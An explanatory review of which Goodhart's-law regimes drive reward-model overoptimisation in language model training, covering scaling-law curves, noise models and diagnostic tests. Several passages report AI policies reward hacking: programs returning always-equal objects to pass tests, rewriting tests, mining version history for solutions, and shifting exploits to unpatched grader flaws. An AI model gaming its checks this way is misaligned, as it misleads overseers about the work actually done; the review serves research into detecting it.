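# Which form of Goodhart's law dominates in language model training: the evidence

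## What are the Goodhart regimes, and how could training data tell them apart?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to steer by it. Later writers extended the idea to targets of every kind. It matters for language models because developers train them by optimising scores that stand in for qualities such as helpfulness or correctness.

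Goodhart's law describes an outcome that can have several causes. The score may contain random error, or it may reward a symptom of quality rather than quality itself. Optimisation may produce outputs unlike any on which the score was accurate. The system may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the score. These causes need different remedies. For example, averaging more ratings reduces random error but does not close a loophole the system has learned to exploit.

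### Graders, policies and optimisation

The *true score* is the quality that developers want, and the *proxy* is the number they optimise in its place. A *grader* is whatever produces the proxy, and the *policy* is the language model that developers train or sample from.

Graders come in three main kinds. A human rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Because ratings are slow and expensive, developers usually collect a large batch of them and train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single number that predicts people's preferences. If an answer can be checked, a program can grade it by running tests on code or comparing a final figure with a known solution. This is called a *verifiable reward*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds a fourth kind, a language model that acts as judge. It works much like a reward model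 but passes on its own blind spots instead of the raters'.

Reward models, human raters and grading programs err in different ways. A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training comparisons. Human raters also make mistakes, and a reward model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat rater error as a separate problem, since a rater may choose an answer that only appears to match what the rater wanted. Grading programs repeat their errors exactly. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time.

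Nobody can observe the true score, so experiments use a stand-in. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model as the stand-in and smaller ones as proxies. Coding studies use a fuller set of tests than the one that determines the reward.

Two methods of optimisation recur in the evidence. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and each training step makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged.

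*KL divergence* measures how far either method has moved the policy from its starting point. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimised policy π,

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over possible answers y. It is the average, over answers that the optimised policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable those answers have become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the value is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, in the hope of keeping the policy among outputs that the reward model can judge.

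### The four regimes

The standard taxonomy comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which formalised an earlier list by Garrabrant. The paper describes a regulator who pursues a goal by selecting on a metric. In language model training, the regulator is the developer, the goal is the true score and the metric is the proxy.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when selecting for a high proxy score selects for error as well as quality. An answer with a very high proxy score is probably good, but the grader has probably also overrated it, so its true score is probably lower than its proxy score. For example, if some raters were careless and a reward model learned from their labels, the top scorer among a hundred answers will tend to be one that the model overrates for no identifiable reason. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with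 any inexact measure.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. It has two variants. In one, the proxy is too simple and omits terms that are small in the familiar range but grow outside it. In the other, the relation between proxy and goal changes at some boundary. For example, if the true score equals the proxy up to a value of 3 and the proxy minus 4 beyond it, an answer with a proxy score of 3.1 has a true score of −0.9. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the learned score keeps rising with length, and a policy that optimises it will write past the point where more text helps.

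*Causal Goodhart* arises when the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding a thin answer does not make it informative. An experimenter could distinguish this from the extremal length case by adding text to answers of ordinary length. Quality would improve for a while in the extremal case but never in the causal one.

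In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, causal Goodhart also requires an intervention. Choosing the longest of several answers the policy already writes preserves the link between length and information, since those answers are mostly long because they contain more information. Training the policy to write longer answers breaks the link. By this definition, best-of-n should suffer less from causal errors than reinforcement learning against the same grader, though Gao and colleagues apply the term to selection as well.

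In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent uses its knowledge of the measure to score well without serving the measure's purpose. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models using tests that compared a program's output with an expected value. Some programs returned an object that counted as equal to any value, so they passed the tests without solving the problem.

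*Reward hacking*, the most common term in current work, covers any high score achieved in a way the developers did not intend, whichever regime causes it.

The four categories overlap because regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart describe the error in the grader, while adversarial Goodhart describes how the policy arrives at an error. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial agents cause harm through the other three mechanisms, by pushing the system into extreme regions, worsening the noise or interfering with causes. Even a complete description of a grader's errors would therefore not show whether the policy was aiming at them.

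*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) used learned graders to judge formal proofs during reinforcement learning, and afterwards checked their verdicts with Lean, a program that verifies proofs exactly. The graders stayed fixed while the policies trained, but the share of invalid proofs that one grader accepted rose from 37.0% to 74.1%. The new proofs may have been unlike those the grader learned from, which would be extremal Goodhart. Training may also have removed the mistakes the grader caught and left those it missed, or the policy may have learned what the grader overlooks. Each explanation would produce a rise in false acceptances, so the rise alone does not tell them apart.

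### What noise alone can do

Regressional Goodhart has a simple case with an exact solution. Let the true score X be normally distributed with mean zero, let Z be independent normal noise with mean zero, and let the proxy be P = X + Z. Among answers with a proxy of p, the expected true score is

E[X | P = p] = p · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

X and P are jointly normal, so the expected value of X given P is linear in P, with slope Cov(X, P)/Var(P). Because X and Z are independent, Cov(X, P) equals Var(X) and Var(P) equals Var(X) + Var(Z).

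If the true score and the noise both have variance 1, the slope is one half, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a true score of 1.5 and the rest is noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the true score, the same proxy score predicts a true score of only 0.75. In best-of-n sampling with unit variances, the winner among 100 answers has an expected proxy score of about 3.5 and an expected true score of about 1.8. Among 1,000 answers, these rise to about 4.6 and 2.3, so the true score keeps improving even as the gap between the two scores widens.

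The slope is positive whatever the variances, so this kind of noise makes the true score fall short of the proxy but never makes it decline as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that if the true score does decline while the proxy rises, either the noise violates the model's assumptions or another regime is present.

A loss of correlation between proxy and goal is weaker evidence that optimisation is doing harm, because the goal can keep improving even after the proxy stops ranking the best answers correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when the goal and the proxy's error are normally distributed, the correlation among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. With unit variances and independent error, it is roughly 1.4 divided by the threshold. The expected goal still rises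 without limit, which is why they call this case "benign".

How much a decline can reveal depends on the assumptions. If the error is still normal but depends on quality, Majka and El-Mhamdi's slope becomes (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z)). This is negative if the grader overrates bad answers strongly enough, which can happen only when the error varies more than the true score does. The true score would then fall from the first step of optimisation, rather than rise and then fall, because the relation between jointly normal variables is always a straight line.

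An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values, though rare, are far more common than a normal distribution allows. With such errors, a very high proxy score almost always reflects one enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, strong selection on the proxy returns the expected true score to the average of unselected answers. So even when noise is the proxy's only flaw, the true score can rise at first and then fall back to that average as selection gets stronger.

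Selecting answers by a proxy cannot push the average true score below its starting level if the proxy's error is independent of the true score. A better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given threshold, so the selected answers are never worse on average than the unselected ones. Under selection, a fall below the starting level therefore rules out independent noise of any shape. Such a fall is possible when the error depends on the true score. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and optimising the proxy drives the expected goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier named the two outcomes in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: a "weak" law, under which further optimisation is useless, and a "strong" one, under which it is harmful.

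Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The same reward model's scores on sequences of random tokens were less clear, but still compatible with light tails. This is mild evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation. It comes from two fairly small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of rewards, so we can only infer the distribution of errors.

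In reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the grader's errors persist. If the grader makes a new random error each time it scores an answer, the errors cancel over many samples. Zhang cites experiments in which training tolerated random flips of up to 15% of verdicts with little loss. Errors that recur every time the grader scores a particular answer do not cancel. In a long training run, the Z that matters is therefore a set of fixed errors in the grader, which count as noise only because they are unrelated to quality. Best-of-n may score each answer only once, so both kinds of error can affect it.

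### Two readings of "adversarial"

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart by the presence of an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. This strict reading covers two forms. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has its own aim from the outset, knows which metric the regulator will select on, and arranges for high values of the metric to coincide with what it wants. In a *cobra effect*, the agent's motive comes from the regulator's own incentive. The name comes from a story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) distinguishes both forms from the other three regimes, which it treats as mistakes of over-optimisation or causal understanding that can happen without an opponent.

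A looser reading, now common in work on language models, requires only that the policy represent what its grader checks and misses, and that it exploit what the grader misses. Researchers call the first requirement *evaluator modelling*. Beigi and colleagues break it into separately measurable abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and identifying a mechanism that would get an incorrect solution accepted. They distinguish this learned capability from *overoptimisation*, the general pattern in which more pressure on a proxy eventually stops improving the true score.

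The looser reading resembles the cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after the incentive as its original goal plus the regulator's metric. For a policy in reinforcement learning, the original term may be negligible, which leaves an agent that pursues only the metric. Whether to call that "a different goal" is partly a matter of taste. Gao and colleagues say that in the adversarial case the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", which would fit either reading.

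The strict and looser readings can classify the same behaviour differently. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes coding agents that, on hard tasks, search a project's version history for the later change that contains the solution, typically after an honest attempt has stalled. The paper attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer, not to intelligence. If so, the strict reading does not apply, because the behaviour does not indicate a separate aim. The looser reading might apply if the agent represents the leak as something the tests will not detect.

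From here on, "adversarial" without a qualifier has the looser sense, because experiments can check whether a policy models its grader. "Strictly adversarial" refers to a policy with an aim of its own beyond the reward. Calling a policy strictly adversarial needs separate evidence, because a policy that knowingly exploits its grader may still have no aim beyond the reward.

### Five tests

The easiest evidence to obtain is the shape of the true-score curve as optimisation proceeds. If the proxy's error is light-tailed independent noise, the true score should rise steadily but stay below the proxy score, whereas extremal error can make it fall. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect extremal failures to arrive sharply and with little warning, and adversarial failures to stay hidden until optimisation is even stronger. However, we cannot safely infer statistical drift from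 a smooth decline or strategic behaviour from a sudden collapse.

Averaging across prompts can hide any number of sharp breaks. Suppose a thousand prompts each have their own exploit, and the true score on a prompt drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the policy finds its exploit. If the policy finds the exploits at an even rate over a thousand training steps, the average true score falls by 0.001 per step, which plots as a straight line.

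A model's behavior can change suddenly without the model having any insight. Suppose an exploit turns up by accident in one answer in a thousand, and training doubles its odds every ten steps because it scores well. The exploit then accounts for 3% of answers after 50 steps, half after 100, and 97% after 150. Chance and steady reinforcement are enough to produce this rise, with no representation of the grader, even though it looks like a sudden discovery on a chart.

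Curves can also hide a change of method. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models trained on programming problems could earn reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests. At first they rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. They then shifted to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on the harder problems, before going back to rewriting tests with a different strategy. Reward was low in the first phase because the cheating failed and scarce in the second because the problems were hard, so only labels on individual answers can distinguish the two phases.

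Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps under two graders and also sampled the untrained model on the same tasks. One grader used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task. Under the weaker grader, the rate at which wrong programs earned reward was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model was already producing the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach exploitation. Without the untrained baseline, the same error rate late in training could have been mistaken for learned exploitation. The conclusion was exploratory rather than preregistered, and it covers short runs of small models.

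A second test is **whether the shortfall depends on the policy's capability when the grader is held fixed**. Random quirks belong to the grader, so they should cause roughly the same shortfall in stronger and weaker policies at the same proxy level. Finding what a grader overlooks takes ability, so the shortfall from exploitation should grow with capability. Gao and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, using two policy sizes. The test is confounded in both directions. A stronger policy solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from exploits. It can also produce a wider range of outputs, so it may move further from those the grader is familiar with, even if it isn't seeking out the grader's errors. Growth with capability is therefore better evidence against pure noise than for the adversarial regime.

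The third is **concentration on a few nameable flaws**, measured by counting the distinct explanations for the answers on which proxy and true score disagree. Errors from noise are scattered over answers with nothing in common, while a learned exploit recurs in a form that an engineer could describe and patch. Causal errors also concentrate, on a feature such as length, so this test separates noise from the rest more readily than it separates causal from adversarial errors.

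Whether rewarded errors look concentrated also depends on whether one counts by task or by technique. In Zhang's data they clustered heavily by task. Their share was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks that an audit had flagged before training as weakly tested than on clean tasks. But in the largest category all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of a hack. Errors that cluster by task but not by technique suggest that weak tests let varied mistakes through.

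The fourth kind of evidence is **signs that the model represents its answer as wrong but likely to score well**. A policy can learn to pad its answers because padding was rewarded, without representing the padding as worthless, whereas a policy that targets a flaw in the scoring represents the gap between score and quality. Researchers look for this in the reasoning that models write before answering, and by questioning the model directly about a given solution. Beigi and colleagues found that, over one training run, the share of exploits that the model's reasoning acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%. The absence of an acknowledgement is much weaker evidence than its presence, because in the same study about a third of the recognition of exploits that direct questions revealed was missing from the written reasoning. An acknowledgement under questioning also does not establish that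 the knowledge guided the original choice, since a model may learn to recognise a trick after using it many times.

The last test, **retargeting**, is to close the flaw, continue training and watch where the errors go. A policy that has only learned a habit will lose it once it stops being rewarded, and must then find another by chance. A policy that models its grader should move to the next flaw faster than an untrained policy would find it. Beigi and colleagues copied a partly trained model, patched two of its grader's three known flaws, and saw the cheating shift to whichever flaw remained. The comparison with an untrained policy is essential because, if the remaining exploit already appears in a small share of answers, plain reinforcement will multiply its odds as in the example above, and the policy will appear to have switched deliberately.

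### Three senses of "dominates"

The dominant regime can be the most *frequent*, the most *harmful* or the *fastest growing*, and these can be different regimes. Suppose 40% of answers contain padding that lowers an answer's true score by 0.02 points, and 1% contain a falsified test result that lowers it by a full point. Across a hundred answers, padding lowers the total score by 0.8 points and falsified results lower it by 1, though padding is forty times as common. If the share of answers with falsified results then doubles with each generation of models while padding holds steady, falsification is also the faster growing problem, but padding remains more frequent for several generations.

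Published claims often concern just one of these senses. Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of surface features, such as verbosity, flattery and formatting, the most common form of reward hacking. This claim is about frequency, and it rests on a survey's assessment of the literature rather than a count of cases. Zhang's experiment shows how far frequency and harm can diverge. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks the model trained on them ended only 0.20 points behind the model trained on the stronger tests. Demski and Garrabrant's view concerns growth, as they expect regressional Goodhart to appear first as optimisation power increases, followed by causal, extremal and finally adversarial Goodhart.

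## What do the curves of learned reward models show?

Measuring a true-score curve with human raters is expensive because it needs many points, and the differences are so small that each point takes many comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people. Researchers in later studies still fit the group's formulas and argue over how to interpret them.

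### A reward model in place of people

The *gold* model, which stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled the better one, so the labels contained no random error and any noise in a proxy came from what it had failed to learn.

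They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas describe the gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and both set R to zero at the start. For best-of-n,

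R(d) = d(α − β d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 standard deviation when d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats of KL, or n near 147. The score falls to about 0.66 at n = 60,000 and to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

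The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With the same α and β, the peak would be at d = 20, or about 400 nats, so β values from one formula cannot be compared with those from the other.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives on the data. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it went on to predict the gold score up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, which they accepted because versions with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

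The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every proxy size, while β fell as proxies grew. More training comparisons generally meant a better gold score and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

### What the coefficients can identify

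The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and faster than the αd term of the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart and attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They expect causal errors to look like regressional ones in these plots. They believe adversarial effects were absent because the models were too weak to manipulate a grader.

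In the best-of-n example, suppose the proxy score rises by 2 for each unit of d. At d = 2, the proxy score is 4 and the gold score is 1. Regressional Goodhart would account for 2 of the 3 points between them, and extremal Goodhart for 1. At d = 4, the gap is 8 points, and each would account for half of it.

The noise model partly supports this division. If the gold and proxy scores are jointly normal, the gold score rises in nearly a straight line with d, with a slope of √2 times the correlation between the two scores, and β is zero. True scores and noise of equal variance give an α of 1 and a proxy slope of 2, as in the example. A β clearly above zero therefore means that the simple noise model is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that the policy has reached unfamiliar answers.

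One problem is that the gap between the slopes depends on the proxy's scale. If we halve every proxy score, the ranking of answers stays the same and so does every winner, but the proxy's slope in the example drops from 2 to 1 and the regressional gap disappears. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies after the experiments so that differences in score would best predict the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs. This calibration already discounts much of the proxy's noise, so the gap between the slopes is a poor measure of how much noise the selection picked up.

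The α of the reinforcement learning formula is also hard to interpret. Since log d is zero at d = 1, α is the gold score at a KL of 1 nat, and the split between the two terms depends on the unit of KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the β term lowers the gold score by 0.35 points at 4 nats. If we measure KL in bits, the same curve needs new coefficients and the reduction becomes 0.44, although the model is the same. On the regressional reading, it is also odd that α was the same for a proxy of 3 million parameters as for one of 3 billion. A more accurate proxy correlates better with the gold score, so early optimisation against it should raise the gold score more.

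As for β, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived a formula of the same shape as the best-of-n one without assuming any regime. They start from a fixed pool of answers and shift weight towards those with high proxy scores. Let Z be the proxy score, standardised to mean zero and variance one, and J the quality of an answer relative to the average. For small amounts of optimisation the gain in quality is approximately

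A√KL + B·KL, with A = √2 E[JZ] and B = E[JZ²] − ⅔ E[JZ] E[Z³].

The first term of B is negative when answers with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. The second term corrects for skew in the proxy scores. B therefore measures how the curve bends, which can have several causes.

Skew in the proxy scores alone can make B negative. Suppose that expected quality is exactly proportional to the proxy score, so J averages ρZ and there is no extremal error at any score. Then B is ρE[Z³]/3. If low outliers give the proxy scores a skewness of −0.75, B is −0.25ρ. Extrapolating the formula would then predict a peak at 8 nats, though quality never falls in this example. Choi and colleagues themselves warn that a negative B means only that gains are starting to slow.

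Gao and colleagues fitted β to curves that decline, which skew cannot explain but uneven noise can. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a grader's errors average zero at every level of quality but vary more at some levels than at others. True scores have a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest receive none. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors. Calculating from these numbers gives an expected true score of about 0.9 at a proxy score of 1.5, 0.45 at 3 and 0.3 at 4. The curve therefore rises and then falls, even though the example has no bias, heavy tails or unfamiliar answers.

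Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found. They leave open a rival explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested did not. If quality fell below its starting level, that would rule out independent heavy-tailed noise. But with coefficients like those in the example, best-of-n would need 400 times as many samples as Gao and colleagues' largest run to produce such a fall.

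The fitted coefficients show that simple normal noise can't fully explain the curves, but they don't identify what else is involved. β shrinks as proxies grow, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that it measures robustness. But larger proxies also make fewer ordinary errors, so the trend fits other explanations too.

### Evidence that unfamiliar answers matter

Experiments that change the grader are better evidence of mechanism than the fit of a curve. If errors on familiar answers were the main problem, a grader that judged those answers more accurately should train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that more accurate graders often did not train better policies.

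One study trained policies to write stories, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as graders and a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some graders gave a verdict at once, and others reasoned first. On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning graders agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Yet the policies trained against reasoning graders reached a lower peak Elo rating (computed from wins in pairwise comparisons) in seven of eight matched settings. Their ratings also fell further after the peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. One reasoning grader produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

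This is expected if the errors that matter are those on new answers the policy produces during training. But the comparison is confounded because the two kinds of grader were trained differently. The gold model also gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the graders that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare a sample of the best outputs, it preferred those from the non-reasoning graders in only 42 of 80 cases.

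Retraining the reward model offers another test of whether unfamiliar answers cause the decline. If they do, training a new reward model on comparisons of the policy's current answers should reduce the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated the size of this effect, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up to d. Splitting a run into k rounds should then add βd log k to the final gold score and leave the α term unchanged.

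*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model as the reference. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to flatten after three. The logarithm implies a similar pattern, since going from one round to three adds 1.1βd and from three to five only 0.5βd. However, each round can also give the reward model more data, which reduces its ordinary errors. A stricter test would fix the total number of comparisons and vary only which answers they covered.

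### Does a larger policy overoptimise more?

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. A proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

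This is evidence that the errors belong to the grader rather than being ones the policy seeks out, because errors a policy seeks out should grow with its capability. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two model sizes and, according to Gao and colleagues, neither model could have attempted an adversarial strategy. It therefore cannot show what happens once a model can.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. The 6-billion-parameter policy moved less far from its starting point with each training step, so plotting by step could rank the two policies differently than plotting by KL. Raychev and colleagues plotted their curves by step. Against a reasoning grader of 4 billion parameters, their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while smaller policies were still improving near the end of the run, at about step 460. Against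 a grader that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold scores. The early peaks may mean that larger policies exploit a weak grader sooner, but Raychev and colleagues do not claim a mechanism.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model that could score unfamiliar answers incorrectly. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's log-probability acts as an implicit reward.

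In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. They used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset as the true score.

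With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Some runs with a loose constraint performed best after training on a quarter of the data. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it overoptimised little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. We therefore can't determine from these curves whether β multiplies d² or d log d, which is another reason not to treat β as a measurement of a particular regime.

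Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little a finite set of comparisons constrains the policy. They give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy treats those two answers relative to each other. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which is not in the data.

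In a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences, training networks with each of the three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell. This is direct evidence of extremal Goodhart, although in a toy problem.

Their language models gave less direct support. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no relation to how good the policy was, much as with the story-writing graders. They also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it much better in the 1-billion-parameter models than in the larger ones, and the smallest models overoptimised almost immediately. (Size means something different here, because a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model.)

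Length is a flaw that engineers can identify and try to correct. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, the trade-off between KL and win rate changed, but overoptimisation remained and may have become worse. So length was one of several ways to get a high implicit reward. The length errors are harder to classify as causal or extremal, since a learned preference for length can produce both.

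### How much improvement the comparisons can support

A different line of work asks how much improvement a set of comparisons could support even if the grader used them perfectly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer with a model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. A policy may depend on M comparisons and may move at most K nats from its starting point. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

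σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, which gives the factor √(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

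They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached under best-of-n, then did the same with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same answers. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variance in these peaks. When they randomly changed a third of the labels, the line still explained about 95 to 96%.

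The result favours a statistical account of where improvement stops. The model contains only selection among random draws with limited information, yet it reproduces how slowly the peak grows. It includes no shortcuts, misleading features or policy that adapts to its grader. Multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

However, each line passes through ten points on a slowly rising curve, and plain log M fits nearly as well as the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variance and the square root 99.2%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. The tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, not normal. The formula evidently fits even when some of its assumptions are violated,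 so its good fit is weak evidence for them.

More importantly for the Goodhart regimes, the theory gives no reason for the true score to fall. Its proxy scores each answer at its expected true score given the comparisons. An answer on which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score, so optimisation does not favour it. Under such a proxy, a larger KL budget can stop raising the true score but cannot lower it. The true score can fall only if the proxy overrates some of the answers it has little data on, which a trained neural network can easily do.

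The experiments do not settle whether the gold score declined or levelled off after its peak. Aouad and colleagues plotted full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but they fitted only the peak of each curve, which does not depend on what happens after it. Their work is therefore compatible with the extremal reading of Gao and colleagues' β. Limited information could set the height of the peak while errors on unfamiliar answers cause the fall.

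### Flaws that the gold model shares

All of these curves use the score from a gold reward model as the true score. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same answers, a policy that exploits the shared error appears to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to real training because of correlation between reward models.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The policy was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and best-of-n selected among its answers using the 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for this question therefore ends higher than it was at the right answer, and an average over many prompts would count the change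 as a small improvement.

A larger case comes from a story-writing run in which the policy and the grader had 4 billion parameters each. At the gold score's peak, 94% of the outputs began with the same line. Someone who read a dozen of these stories would mind the repetition, though someone who read only two might not. The gold model could not penalise repetition across a collection because it compared stories in pairs and had learned from votes on human-written Reddit stories.

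A stronger reference catches more errors but still misses some. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model graded answers against lists of criteria, and a stronger panel of judges checked its decisions. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly credited. From the first measurement to the last, that share rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 points in science. This check detects errors only when the panel disagrees with the grader, so an answer that fooled both counted as real progress.

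The opposite mistake is possible when the reference judges outputs by different criteria from the people who supplied the training data. Rafailov and colleagues trained on summaries with human preference labels but used GPT-4's judgments as the true score, so part of the decline they measured could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the raters. Gao and colleagues' design rules this out because the gold model also produced the training labels.

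### Measurements against people

Human ratings would expose flaws that two models share, but few studies collect them along a whole curve. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, reported human win rates for finished models. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. Training with PPO on human preferences raised this to 55%, and best-of-16 reached 51%. PPO on simulated preferences reached 43%, which was no improvement on the starting model, and PPO on preferences from GPT-4 reached 50%. These figures cannot show whether a policy had been better earlier in training.

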